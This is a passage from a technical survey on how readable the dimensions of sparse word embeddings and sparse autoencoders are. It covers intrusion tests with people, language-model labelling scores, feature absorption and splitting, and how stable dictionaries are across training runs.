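SPINE's scores came from a vocabulary of about 15,000 frequent words. Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, tested SPINE and SINr on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. They used three top words and an intruder from the bottom 30% of the ranking, and left out most names. The annotators were 19 master's students in language processing, and three or four of them answered each question. They could choose one word, hesitate between two, or report that they saw no intruder or no theme. The study had two versions of SINr, one with 22,807 dimensions and one with 4,708:

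| Answer | SPINE | SINr, longer | SINr, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the intruder | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Found that all four words belonged together | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Chose a wrong word | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Saw no theme | 19% | 14% | 15% |

The annotators found the intruder without hesitation 31% to 36% of the time, or 53% to 60% counting the times they hesitated between two words and one was the intruder. Neither range is directly comparable with a chance score of 25%. The first is too strict because many annotators didn't settle on a single word, and the second is generous because two of the four words picked at random will include the intruder half the time. When annotators did choose a single word, they were right 72% of the time for SPINE, and 63% and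 74% for the two versions of SINr.

For a rough comparison with the English results, we can assume that everyone who hesitated had picked one of their two words at random, and that everyone who saw no intruder or no theme had guessed. The scores would then have been about 51% for SPINE, and 47% and 52% for SINr. These are well above chance, but after adjusting for guessing they are only about half of SPINE's score in English.

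The larger vocabulary is a plausible reason, since it includes many rare words that can rank highest on a dimension. But SPINE was also run with the settings that Subramanian and colleagues had chosen for a much smaller vocabulary. It still had only 1,000 dimensions, so each had to cover far more words.

Prouteau and colleagues didn't test any dense vectors in French. In their 2024 paper, they instead compared SINr's 62% with the 26% that word2vec scored in the SPINE study. This comparison isn't valid because the 62% comes from four-word questions and includes hesitations and cases where the annotators saw no intruder, while the 26% comes from majority answers to five-word questions in another language.

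### Why similar dense vectors get different scores

Dense vectors scored 57% in the SPOWV study, while in the SPINE study GloVe scored 23% and word2vec scored 26%. Chance was 20% in both studies, and two of the four sets of dense vectors in the SPOWV study were also GloVe and skip-gram vectors.

The choice of dimensions probably explains much of the gap. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each dense set, while Subramanian and colleagues tested all 300. The scores for SVD show how much this choice can matter. SVD orders its dimensions by how much of the data they account for, so the 300-dimension model consists of the first 300 dimensions of the 1,000-dimension one. People found 46% of the intruders in the first 300 dimensions but only 28% in a random sample from all 1,000. These figures imply a score of about 20% for the last 700 dimensions,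 barely above the 17% expected by chance.

The two studies also had different judges and vocabularies, and the other two sets in the SPOWV study have no counterpart in the SPINE study.

Combining several people's answers can also change a score. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of finding the intruder among five words, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four. The majority answer will be right about 83% of the time. If each person has only a 25% chance, it will be right about 26% of the time. Majority votes can therefore widen the gap between readable and unreadable vectors, though by less if some questions are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone.

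SPOWV's scores vary just as much, from 71% in the original study to 28% and 42% in the SPINE study. Subramanian and colleagues shortened its codes to 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE's and describe them as non-negative, whereas the original test used signed codes. So only comparisons within a study are reliable, and even those depend on how well the researchers tuned each method.

### Scores that need no people

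Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic scores. Coherence scores typically measure how often a dimension's top words occur together in a large collection of texts. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using a coherence score that correlates with human judgements, from Lau, Newman and Baldwin's *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (2014). But word embeddings are also built from co-occurrences, so a high score may partly reflect this shared source.

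Another score, DistRatio, imitates the intrusion test. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) defines it as the average, over all dimensions, of

(average distance from the top words to the intruder) / (average distance between the top words).

A value of 1 means that the intruder is no further from the top words than those words are from one another. The result depends on whether the distances match people's sense of which words are related.

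Şenel and colleagues object that word intrusion gives only a yes or no for each dimension. They instead score each end of a dimension by how well its extreme words match human-made categories. This gives a graded measure of readability, but it misses themes outside those categories. With enough judges, word intrusion can also give a graded score, the share of people who find the intruder, as in the original test by Chang and colleagues.

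A knowledge base covers a much wider range of themes. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues used ConceptNet, which connects words and phrases with links such as "lemon has the property sour". They recoded 300-dimension GloVe vectors into 1,000 non-negative dimensions, using three different dictionaries. One was learned much as in NNSE, one was built from clusters of words, and one was built from single words with nearly perpendicular vectors.

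For each dimension, they counted the links separating its top ten words from one another, and those separating ten random words with a value of zero in that dimension. The top words were closer together in 66% to 73% of the dimensions, depending on the dictionary. This is a modest result, since chance alone would give about half. In one of the clearest dimensions, *maize*, *crops*, *wheat* and similar words were 1.87 links apart on average, compared with 3.96 for the random words.

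Some of the failures come from the dimensions and others from ConceptNet. The top words of one dimension, which included *contiguity*, *plume*, *maghreb* and *snowboarder*, were further apart than the random words. In another dimension, ConceptNet linked *trad* to *volcanologist* through "music" and "rock", so the two meanings of "rock" made unrelated words look close.

Balogh and colleagues also labelled each dimension with the ConceptNet concept that best matched its active words. One dimension's top words were *porgy*, *tchaikovsky*, *bluebeard*, *falstaff* and *ariadne*, which suggest opera, but its label was Greek mythology. They didn't run either test on dense vectors, so the results don't show that sparse coding made the dimensions more readable.

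### Which property makes the difference

None of the tests with people isolates the effect of length, sparsity or non-negativity. NNSE differs from SVD in sparsity and non-negativity. SPINE differs from GloVe in length, sparsity, non-negativity and training objective. To separate these effects, researchers could recode the same vectors several times, changing one property at a time, and ask people the same kind of question about each version.

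Faruqui and colleagues had signed and non-negative codes for the same vectors but showed people only the signed ones, so they didn't isolate the effect of sign. The signed codes were still more readable than the dense vectors, which shows that readability can improve without requiring values to be non-negative.

The closest thing to such an experiment is a test of independent component analysis (ICA), which picks new axes for finished vectors. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, applied it to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. The new vectors also had 512 dimensions, could contain negative values, and were not forced to contain exact zeros. For both ends of each dimension, three annotators tried to find one intruder placed among four top words. They found it for 31% of the ends of the original dimensions and 42% of the ends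 of the ICA dimensions. All three found it for 90 of the original ends and 190 of the new ones.

Changing the axes alone can therefore make dimensions more readable. Sparsity is still relevant, because ICA looks for axes along which the values don't follow a bell curve. On most of the axes it found, most words had values near zero and a smaller group had values well away from zero in one direction.

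That pattern also favours non-negative codes. About 70% of the ICA dimensions were one-sided in this way, and people could usually read only one end of a dimension. Musil and Mareček therefore put the highest achievable score at around 50%. It should be nearer 60%, because people will sometimes guess correctly at the unreadable ends. Most signed dimensions of sparse autoencoders weren't readable at both ends either.

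Balogh and colleagues varied sparsity while keeping the input, length and sign rule the same, though they tested the codes with ConceptNet instead of people. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the average number of active dimensions per word from 187 to 53. The top 50 words of each dimension then matched its label better, but the dimension was active for fewer of the label's other words. Some of that loss is automatic, because dimensions are active for fewer words overall. The gain in precision supports the claim that sparsity narrows themes.

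There is little evidence from people on how an embedding's length affects its readability, and the results are mixed. NNSE and SPINE gave conflicting results, and the shorter version of SINr did slightly better than the longer one. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the dimensions of sparse autoencoders to concepts that people had marked in images. They then checked the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. Making the codes more overcomplete could weaken the match, and medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance.

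### Language models as labellers and judges

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of dimensions, far too many for people to check, so researchers have language models write and score a label for each one. A good label can help a reader. When Templeton gave people the built-in name of a Word Equations dimension as a hint, they found significantly more intruders (p = 0.040).

*DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers collect 128-token passages that strongly activate a dimension, others that activate it less strongly, and random ones. A language model reads some of the strongest passages, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict which passages in an unmarked set activate the dimension. The score is the share of correct predictions.

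According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), this approach goes back to a 2023 method from OpenAI in which GPT-4 simulated a dimension's activity. EleutherAI's Delphi system later made scoring about 150 times cheaper with simpler questions and open models. Four kinds of score are now common:

- **Simulation:** a model predicts how strongly each token activates the dimension.
- **Detection:** a model predicts whether a passage activates it at all.
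- **Fuzzing:** a model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.
- **Purity:** a model judges whether the highest values occur only with the labelled concept.

Different scores favour different labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that detection, fuzzing and purity penalise labels that are too narrow but can reward ones that are slightly too broad. If a dimension is active only for citrus fruit, the label "fruit" can still score well, because it covers every active passage and random passages seldom mention other fruit. Scoring a label by asking a model to write new passages from it has the opposite bias, because many passages about fruit won't activate the dimension.

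The scores also depend heavily on incidental choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 dimensions in each of two language models while varying the text collection, the sample of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the labels' wording. Together, these choices accounted for more variation in every score than the autoencoder's design. For the simulation score on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

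Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if a dimension keeps its score under different conditions and near 0 if it doesn't. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its reliability was high when only the label's wording changed (0.82 and 0.93 for the two models) but low with a new sample of passages from the same collection (0.18 and 0.07). Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed (0.24 and 0.27).

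The average scores do not show this instability. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the ten dimensions with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who studies the highest-scoring dimensions may therefore be choosing them largely by luck. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are consistent, but not whether they measure what people find readable.

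Recent studies compare the models' judgements with people's. In *C2R* (2026), three annotators repeated the labelling and scoring for 30 dimensions. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automatic scores was 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 dimensions were. One agreed with the automatic pass-or-fail result for 38 dimensions and the other for 37. But a plausible label may still be wrong, and the researchers didn't have to predict a dimension's activity from its label.

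In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for the dimensions of a medical search system and predicted whether each of 30 passages would activate a given dimension. Their combined predictions were right for 27 passages. But the researchers drew the dimensions from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result doesn't apply to a typical dimension. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tests labels for Gemma Scope 2 across languages and scripts, still calls the reliability of such labels an open concern.

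A bad score can mean that the dimension has no theme or that the label describes it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by returning to the intrusion test. They also argue that people may recognise a pattern they can't sum up in a sentence. Each of their questions has four short passages that activate a dimension about equally strongly, and an intruder that activates other dimensions but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder.

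Paulo and Belrose answered the intruder questions themselves for 56 dimensions of sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For the passages with the strongest activity, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the dimensions scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Language models can also take this test. On the same dimensions, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were mostly lower. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders. Musil and Mareček had earlier given their word questions to GPT-3.5. The model tended to choose words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times with the words in rotated order and required at least three correct answers to pass. It passed 28% of the questions for word2vec and 46% for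 ICA, close to the human results.

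## What a theme label leaves out

When people can spot an intruder placed among a dimension's top words, the top words have something in common. Calling the dimension "the fruit dimension" also implies that it is active whenever fruit is involved and seldom otherwise, and the top words can't establish either.

### The words below the top five

In the 1,000-dimension version of NNSE, a dimension is active for 1,818 words on average, so the five words in an intrusion question make up 0.28% of them. Those five are the words with the highest values, not a random sample, so we can't assume the other 1,800 or so words share their theme.

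Yet a person who looks up a word usually depends on those other 1,800. A thousand dimensions have only 5,000 top-five places, so at least 85% of the 35,560 words are not in the top five of any dimension. For example, Murphy and colleagues print nine or ten top words for each of the five strongest dimensions of "motorbike", and "motorbike" isn't in any of the lists. The reader has to assume that a theme shared by *bike*, *harley* and *biker* also holds for lower-ranked words such as "motorbike".

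A theme label based on one collection of texts may not fit another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed this for a different kind of vector. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model whose final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, each the value of one neuron. For a random selection of neurons, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in a collection. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who had read only one collection would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

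Directions chosen at random did just as well. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to similar sentences lying close together in BERT's space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a pattern, even if the direction doesn't represent anything. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences for a direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection.

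BERT's neurons are dense and signed, so this result doesn't show that sparse codes have the same problem. The test was also lenient, because a pattern needed to appear in only three of the ten sentences and could be as slight as a shared length. In the SPINE study, dense word vectors barely beat chance on the stricter intrusion test, so a coherent list of top words is harder to get by accident. But with any method that interprets a dimension from its top items, the label may describe what one collection of text happens to contain.

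In their intrusion test for sparse autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose included passages with weak as well as strong activations, and split them into ten groups by strength. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest passages than for the weakest, but it was well above chance in every group. For the most readable dimensions, it was above 75% even in the weaker groups.

Paulo and Belrose then gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activate the same dimension, four from one strength group and one from another. If a dimension only marks whether a single theme is present, strength shouldn't matter, and the model should pick the odd passage only by chance, 20% of the time. It picked a weak passage out of four strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong passage out of four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. If the dimension marked a theme that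 comes in degrees, the odd passage should be about equally easy to spot in both cases. They conclude that most dimensions can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. The difference between the two cases would make sense if the strong passages closely resemble one another and the weak ones are so varied that a strong one doesn't stand out among them.

### Topics, categories and grammar

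Even a theme that holds all the way down the list may be a topic, a category, a property or a point of grammar. NNSE has all of these, including the separate dimension for plural fruits. A dimension that Murphy and colleagues drew at random has *nosy, averse, leery, unsympathetic, snotty*, which are all adjectives and all unfriendly, and another has places in southern England. The same mixture appears in the code for "motorbike":

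| Weight | First five top words | Apparent theme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | bike, mtb, bikes, harley, motorcycle | Cycling and motorcycling |
| 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak, skateboard | Leisure vehicles |
| 0.15 | sedan, dealership, dealerships, dealer, convertible | Car sales |
| 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer, attorneys, lawyers | Accidents and litigation |
| 0.08 | earnhardt, speedway, irl, indy, racing | Motor racing |

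A positive weight shows that a word is related to a dimension's theme, but not how. The weight of 0.84 for "pear" on the fruit dimension means that a pear is a fruit, while the weight of 0.10 for "motorbike" on the litigation dimension means that motorbikes come up in legal writing about injuries. Readers who know that a motorbike is a leisure vehicle, that dealers sell them and that people sue after crashes can easily work out how the word relates to each of its themes. But someone who looked up an unfamiliar product name and found a weight on the litigation dimension couldn't tell whether the product was a legal service or something that injures people.

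The mixture probably comes from the two kinds of count used to build NNSE. Counts of grammatical relations group words that can fill the same place in a sentence, such as the names of fruits, and counts of appearances in documents group words that appear in the same documents, such as *injury* and *lawyer*. Murphy and colleagues planned to study how the two kinds of count correspond to topics and attributes. The intrusion test doesn't distinguish the two kinds of group, because *lawyer, injury, accident* is as coherent a list as *peach, mango, melon*.

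A list of themes also leaves out how the themes fit together. The code for "motorbike" doesn't record whether the lawsuits have anything to do with the racing. The problem is general, because a code rebuilds its input by adding directions, and a sum has no structure. Klindt and colleagues found that in a vision model, the vector for "ball" subtracted from the vector for "pink ball" leaves something like "pink", and adding this to "elephant" gives roughly the vector for "pink elephant". If such sums were exact, then

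pink elephant + ball = elephant + pink + ball = elephant + pink ball.

If an image's vector were exactly the sum of its theme vectors, a picture of a pink elephant next to a plain ball would have the same vector, and therefore the same code, as one of a plain elephant next to a pink ball. A reader would see the correct themes, elephant, pink and ball, but couldn't tell which object was pink. In practice the sum is only approximate, and the remainder may contain that information. A dictionary could also include a direction for "pink elephant". Researchers usually count such combined dimensions as a fault because they hide the separate themes, but they are one way for a code to record which themes belong together.

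### Themes that split

The set of themes also depends on the length of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a theme that has one dimension in a short dictionary has several narrower dimensions in a longer dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder with about 16,000 dimensions had separate dimensions for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a problem, because a reader can easily find both dimensions and may even prefer them to a single one.

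Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) see splitting as a more serious problem in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If a punctuation dimension splits into full stops, commas and question marks, no dimension represents punctuation in general, although the language model may well still use that concept. Someone searching the dictionary for it would wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. *DECODE* (2026) describes another problem, "incoherent splitting", in which the boundary between two split dimensions is arbitrary, so an accurate label for one would fit the other about as well.

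### Why a general theme develops holes

A general dimension can also remain in a longer dictionary but stop being active for some of the cases its label covers. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption". To detect it, they needed a theme with unambiguous right answers, so they chose first letters. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts asking for a word's first letter, and trained a simple classifier to recognise each letter from the model's internal state.

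In one autoencoder, a dimension seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive for "short", even though a classifier detected the S and the model could spell the word. A different dimension, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active instead.

The direction of the "short" dimension had a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main dimension's. But the "short" dimension's value was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of "S" to the model's state. Setting it to zero harmed the model's answer far more than removing any other dimension did. When the researchers first took the S component out of its direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" dimension therefore carried the information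 that the word starts with S, which a reader would not expect from either label.

The sparsity penalty rewards the arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. The vector for "sand" contains only the first, and the vector for "short" is the sum of both. One dictionary keeps the two directions separate. In the other, the "short" direction is the sum:

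| Word and dictionary | Weight on "starts with S" | Weight on "short" | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand", either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "short", separate directions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "short", S absorbed into "short" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, so their reconstruction errors are equal. But absorption lowers the average L1 penalty from 2p + q to p + q, where *p* is the share of tokens that are "short" and *q* is the share that are other words with S. The combined direction in this example has a length of 1.41. Where directions must have length 1, as in Gemma Scope 2, its weight rises to 1.41, which is still less than the total weight of 2 without absorption. Absorption also lowers a penalty on the number of active dimensions, because "short" then uses one dimension instead of two. This reasoning depends on the penalty, not the encoder, so it also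 applies to NNSE's objective.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause using artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the specific dimension absorbed the general one. The effect was weaker when the general feature accompanied the specific one only 95% of the time, with the value of the general dimension falling from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. In real language models, they found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in longer and sparser codes. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those in which the general dimension is completely inactive and a single other dimension takes over.

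The reverse can happen as well, with one general direction replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, although they take care to distinguish it from the first-letter kind. In their model, the direction for each specific thing, such as an apple or a pear, is a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. Suppose *k* fruits are present at once and each active dimension costs λ. Coding each fruit separately costs λk and leaves no error. Using the fruit direction alone costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The general direction is therefore cheaper when

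λ > α²k / (k − 1).

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. When only one fruit is present, using the general direction is never better, because it adds error without saving any dimensions. This fits the first-letter result. A token is usually one word, so the most efficient code is a specific direction that includes the general one.

On artificial data, the formula predicted the change from one regime to the other to within about 5%. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160M, is weaker, consisting of correlations in the predicted direction across families of nouns. The researchers developed the measures behind these correlations after finding that family size dominated their preregistered test, but they fixed the measures before scoring new families.

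First letters are an unusually clear-cut theme. For most dimensions, there is no list of which text should activate them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a test that doesn't need one. The researchers showed a language model 15 passages that activate a dimension, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the dimension. In an autoencoder with about a million dimensions, they tested 1,347 whose labels had high automatic scores. Of these, 82 (6%) were active for at most half of the new passages, and 23 for at most a fifth.

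In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a dimension as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitations don't explain the failures. The 6% may also be too low for the dictionary as a whole, because the test left out about four fifths of the dimensions, which were either rarely active or dependent on a longer context. Tian and colleagues compared seven dictionary designs and found that average sensitivity fell in all of them as the dictionary got larger.

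### Nested dictionaries and what they cost

Bussmann and colleagues reduce absorption by training several nested dictionaries. Their largest autoencoder had 65,536 dimensions. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the input without the rest, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The objective sums the squared errors of these four reconstructions and the full one.

In the example of "short", suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 dimensions and "short" is not. If the S dimension is active, the smallest dictionary lacks only the "short" part, and its squared error is 1. If the S dimension is inactive, the error is 2. A hole in the general theme therefore has a price that it didn't have before. Bussmann and colleagues measured the effect on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active dimensions:

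| Measure | Standard autoencoder | Nested autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Dimensions needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the input accounted for | 72% | 70% |

Training the nested autoencoders took about 50% longer than training standard ones. Their dimensions were about as easy for a language model to label, but the experiments didn't test this with people. For a small model trained on children's stories, a standard autoencoder with 300 dimensions had one for female words, such as *she*, *girl*, *Lily* and *Sue*. With 1,000 dimensions, the general dimension was no longer active for *Lily*, which had its own dimension. A nested autoencoder with 25,000 dimensions had both a *Lily* dimension and a general one that was still active for *Lily*.

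The inner dictionaries are also short, which causes a less visible problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that a dictionary with too few dimensions mixes themes that occur together, much as one with too few active dimensions does. In the paper's simplest test, a single dimension had to represent two features. The second feature occurred in a fifth of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The learned direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A heavier sparsity penalty didn't help, because mixing in the second feature doesn't make the dimension active any more often.

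They also measured this mixing in Gemma-2-2B, by adding dimensions to a trained autoencoder and checking whether the old directions lost a part that the new ones took over. One added dimension represented links to style sheets in web pages, and the existing dimension that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Mixing was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 dimensions or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. Shortening a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore makes mixing worse. Weighting each inner dictionary about three quarters as much as the next larger one in the objective improved most scores, but both faults remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same dimensions appear in every training run.

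### Meanings that need several dimensions

The ideas of splitting and absorption both depend on a theme having its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes meanings that are represented by a shape rather than a single direction. In some language models, the states for the days of the week form a heptagon, in order, and those for the months form a twelve-sided figure. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does, and "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday.

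A sparse, non-negative code can represent this circle perfectly without making it visible to a reader. With one direction for each day, every day needs only one active dimension with a weight of 1, and no exact code has a lower L1 penalty. The labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would be correct, but nothing in the code for Monday indicates that Tuesday comes next. That information is in the angles between the dictionary's directions, which a person who reads only labels and weights doesn't see. On a regular heptagon, the cosine between Monday and each of its neighbours is 0.62, while for the two days furthest away it is −0.90.

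A state halfway between Sunday and Monday on the circle would have a weight of 0.55 on each day's dimension. A text about both days would activate the same two dimensions, so a reader couldn't tell from the list of active themes whether the subject was a moment around midnight or a long weekend.

How much of this matters depends on whether models use the space between the days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the continuous circle. It compares nearly 50,000 passages of ordinary web text that end in a weekday with versions that end in each of the other six. If the preceding text shifts all seven versions in the same way, a state between Monday and Tuesday may reflect the context and not a time between the two days. Seven separate dimensions would lose less information if the days are spokes than if they are points on a continuous circle.

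Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more general limits in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A dimension with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. If cold, warm and hot lie along a line, no single dimension can be active for warm things only, because any boundary that puts warm on the active side also puts cold or hot there. Two dimensions can identify warm things together if one is active for everything above cold and the other for everything below hot. Only warm things then activate both, so a person who labels the dimensions one at a time won't find the concept.

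Even combinations of this kind can't represent every concept. If pears lie in the middle of the other fruits, any set of flat boundaries that encloses the other fruits also encloses the pears, so "fruit other than pears" has no exact representation. This is one reason adding more dimensions doesn't always separate a narrow theme from the rest of a broad one. The proofs show which concepts a code could represent with enough dimensions, but training may not find even those.

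### Dimensions that are active almost everywhere

Some dimensions of sparse autoencoders are active for a large share of tokens. They seem to defeat the purpose of a sparse code, and many researchers have suspected they are by-products of training. Gemma Scope 2's training included a penalty to discourage them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) argues that they often represent something real.

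Sun and Stolfo's main evidence comes from removing the part of the model's state that the frequently active dimensions represent, then training new autoencoders on what was left. Few new frequently active dimensions appeared. If the training procedure produced them regardless of the data, they should have come back. Sun and Stolfo also found that these dimensions tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. The ban on negative values would produce such pairs for any quantity that every token has and that can be positive or negative.

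Some dimensions track a token's position in the text, its part of speech, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others help keep track of context or promote output tokens that begin with a certain letter. These dimensions mostly concern structure in the model's early layers, meaning in the middle layers, and the output in the last layers.

The retraining test is good evidence that the dimensions reflect the model's states, but they can still be hard to read. One class that Sun and Stolfo describe reconstructs a principal component, the kind of axis that made SVD vectors hard to read. Top passages are also a poor guide to dimensions that are often active. If a dimension is active for half of two million tokens, the ten strongest passages represent only one in 100,000 of its activations. For a dimension that tracks position, those passages may have no topic in common, and a reader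 who looks for one could easily discard the dimension as noise or give it a false theme. Penalising frequent activity avoids these dimensions, but the model's states still contain position and uncertainty, so the autoencoder has to leave that information out or spread it over dimensions with other labels.

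## Whether the dimensions are stable and useful

A reader usually sees the dimensions from a single training run. Most of these methods start from random values, and their objectives have several local minima, so a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary that fits about as well. If the first run has a dimension labeled "fruit" and the second has none, that dimension may reflect chance in the first run more than the structure of the data.

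### Ten runs of the same word embedding

Prouteau and colleagues trained Word2vec, SPINE and SINr ten times each on two collections of English text. They compared the runs by nearest-neighbour variation, which for a word *w* and two models is

variation(w) = 1 − (neighbours of w that both models list) / N,

where N is the length of each model's list of nearest neighbours. If six of the ten nearest neighbours of "pear" are the same in both models, the variation is 0.4.

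SPINE's variation between runs was mostly above 0.8, so two runs typically agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. Word2vec's variation was between 0.38 and 0.50, and SINr's was lower still, even for lists of 50 neighbours. SPINE recodes Word2vec vectors, which already differ from run to run, and its own training adds variation.

SINr varies less because its only random step is the order in which the Louvain algorithm visits the words. Once the communities are fixed, each value is a ratio of link weights, which involves no randomness. Prouteau and colleagues compared the communities from the ten runs using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical divisions, and got averages of 0.967 and 0.959.

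However, this measure tends to be high when communities are small. SINr divides the 20,814 words of the smaller collection into 4,460 communities. If these were all the same size, two random divisions would score about 0.82 (2 − ln 20,814 / ln 4,460), and about 0.79 for the larger collection. The communities are far more alike than chance would make them, but less similar than one might assume from the score of 0.967.

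Comparing neighbours is also an indirect test of whether dimensions are stable. Rotating a set of vectors changes the dimensions but not the neighbours, so low variation in neighbours between runs doesn't prove that the runs found the same dimensions. High variation is more informative, because if two SPINE runs had found the same dimensions with the same values, even in a different order, all the neighbours would have matched. A stable dimension can still be hard to interpret. SVD gives the same axes each time it runs on the same table, as long as the singular values differ, so the axis that grouped "pear" with "action" and "government" would return every time.

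Most of this variation doesn't show up in average test scores. Guillot and colleagues also trained each model ten times and measured how well its similarities matched human ratings. On MEN, a test with 3,000 word pairs, SPINE's correlation on the larger collection averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and SINr's averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.0006. The test covers frequent words, and a model can score well by ranking the pairs roughly correctly, such as putting "tiger" and "cat" above "forest" and "graveyard". A word's ten nearest neighbours can depend on tiny differences among thousands of candidates, which is probably why they change while the score barely does.

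Checking stability requires training a model repeatedly, which takes much longer with SPINE than with SINr. On the larger collection, one SPINE run took Prouteau and colleagues about ten hours, so ten runs take about 100 hours. Ten SINr runs take about one hour because they can all use the same word network.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers can compare the dimensions of sparse autoencoders directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on internal states of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, was different. Because the order of the dimensions is arbitrary, an algorithm matched each dimension in one autoencoder with one in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized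 average cosine similarity, separately for the encoder and the decoder. A dimension counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 dimensions. Autoencoders with 131,000 dimensions trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with seven more autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the dimensions in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding dimensions or letting more of them be active at once reduced it. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that runs shared more than 90% of their dimensions.

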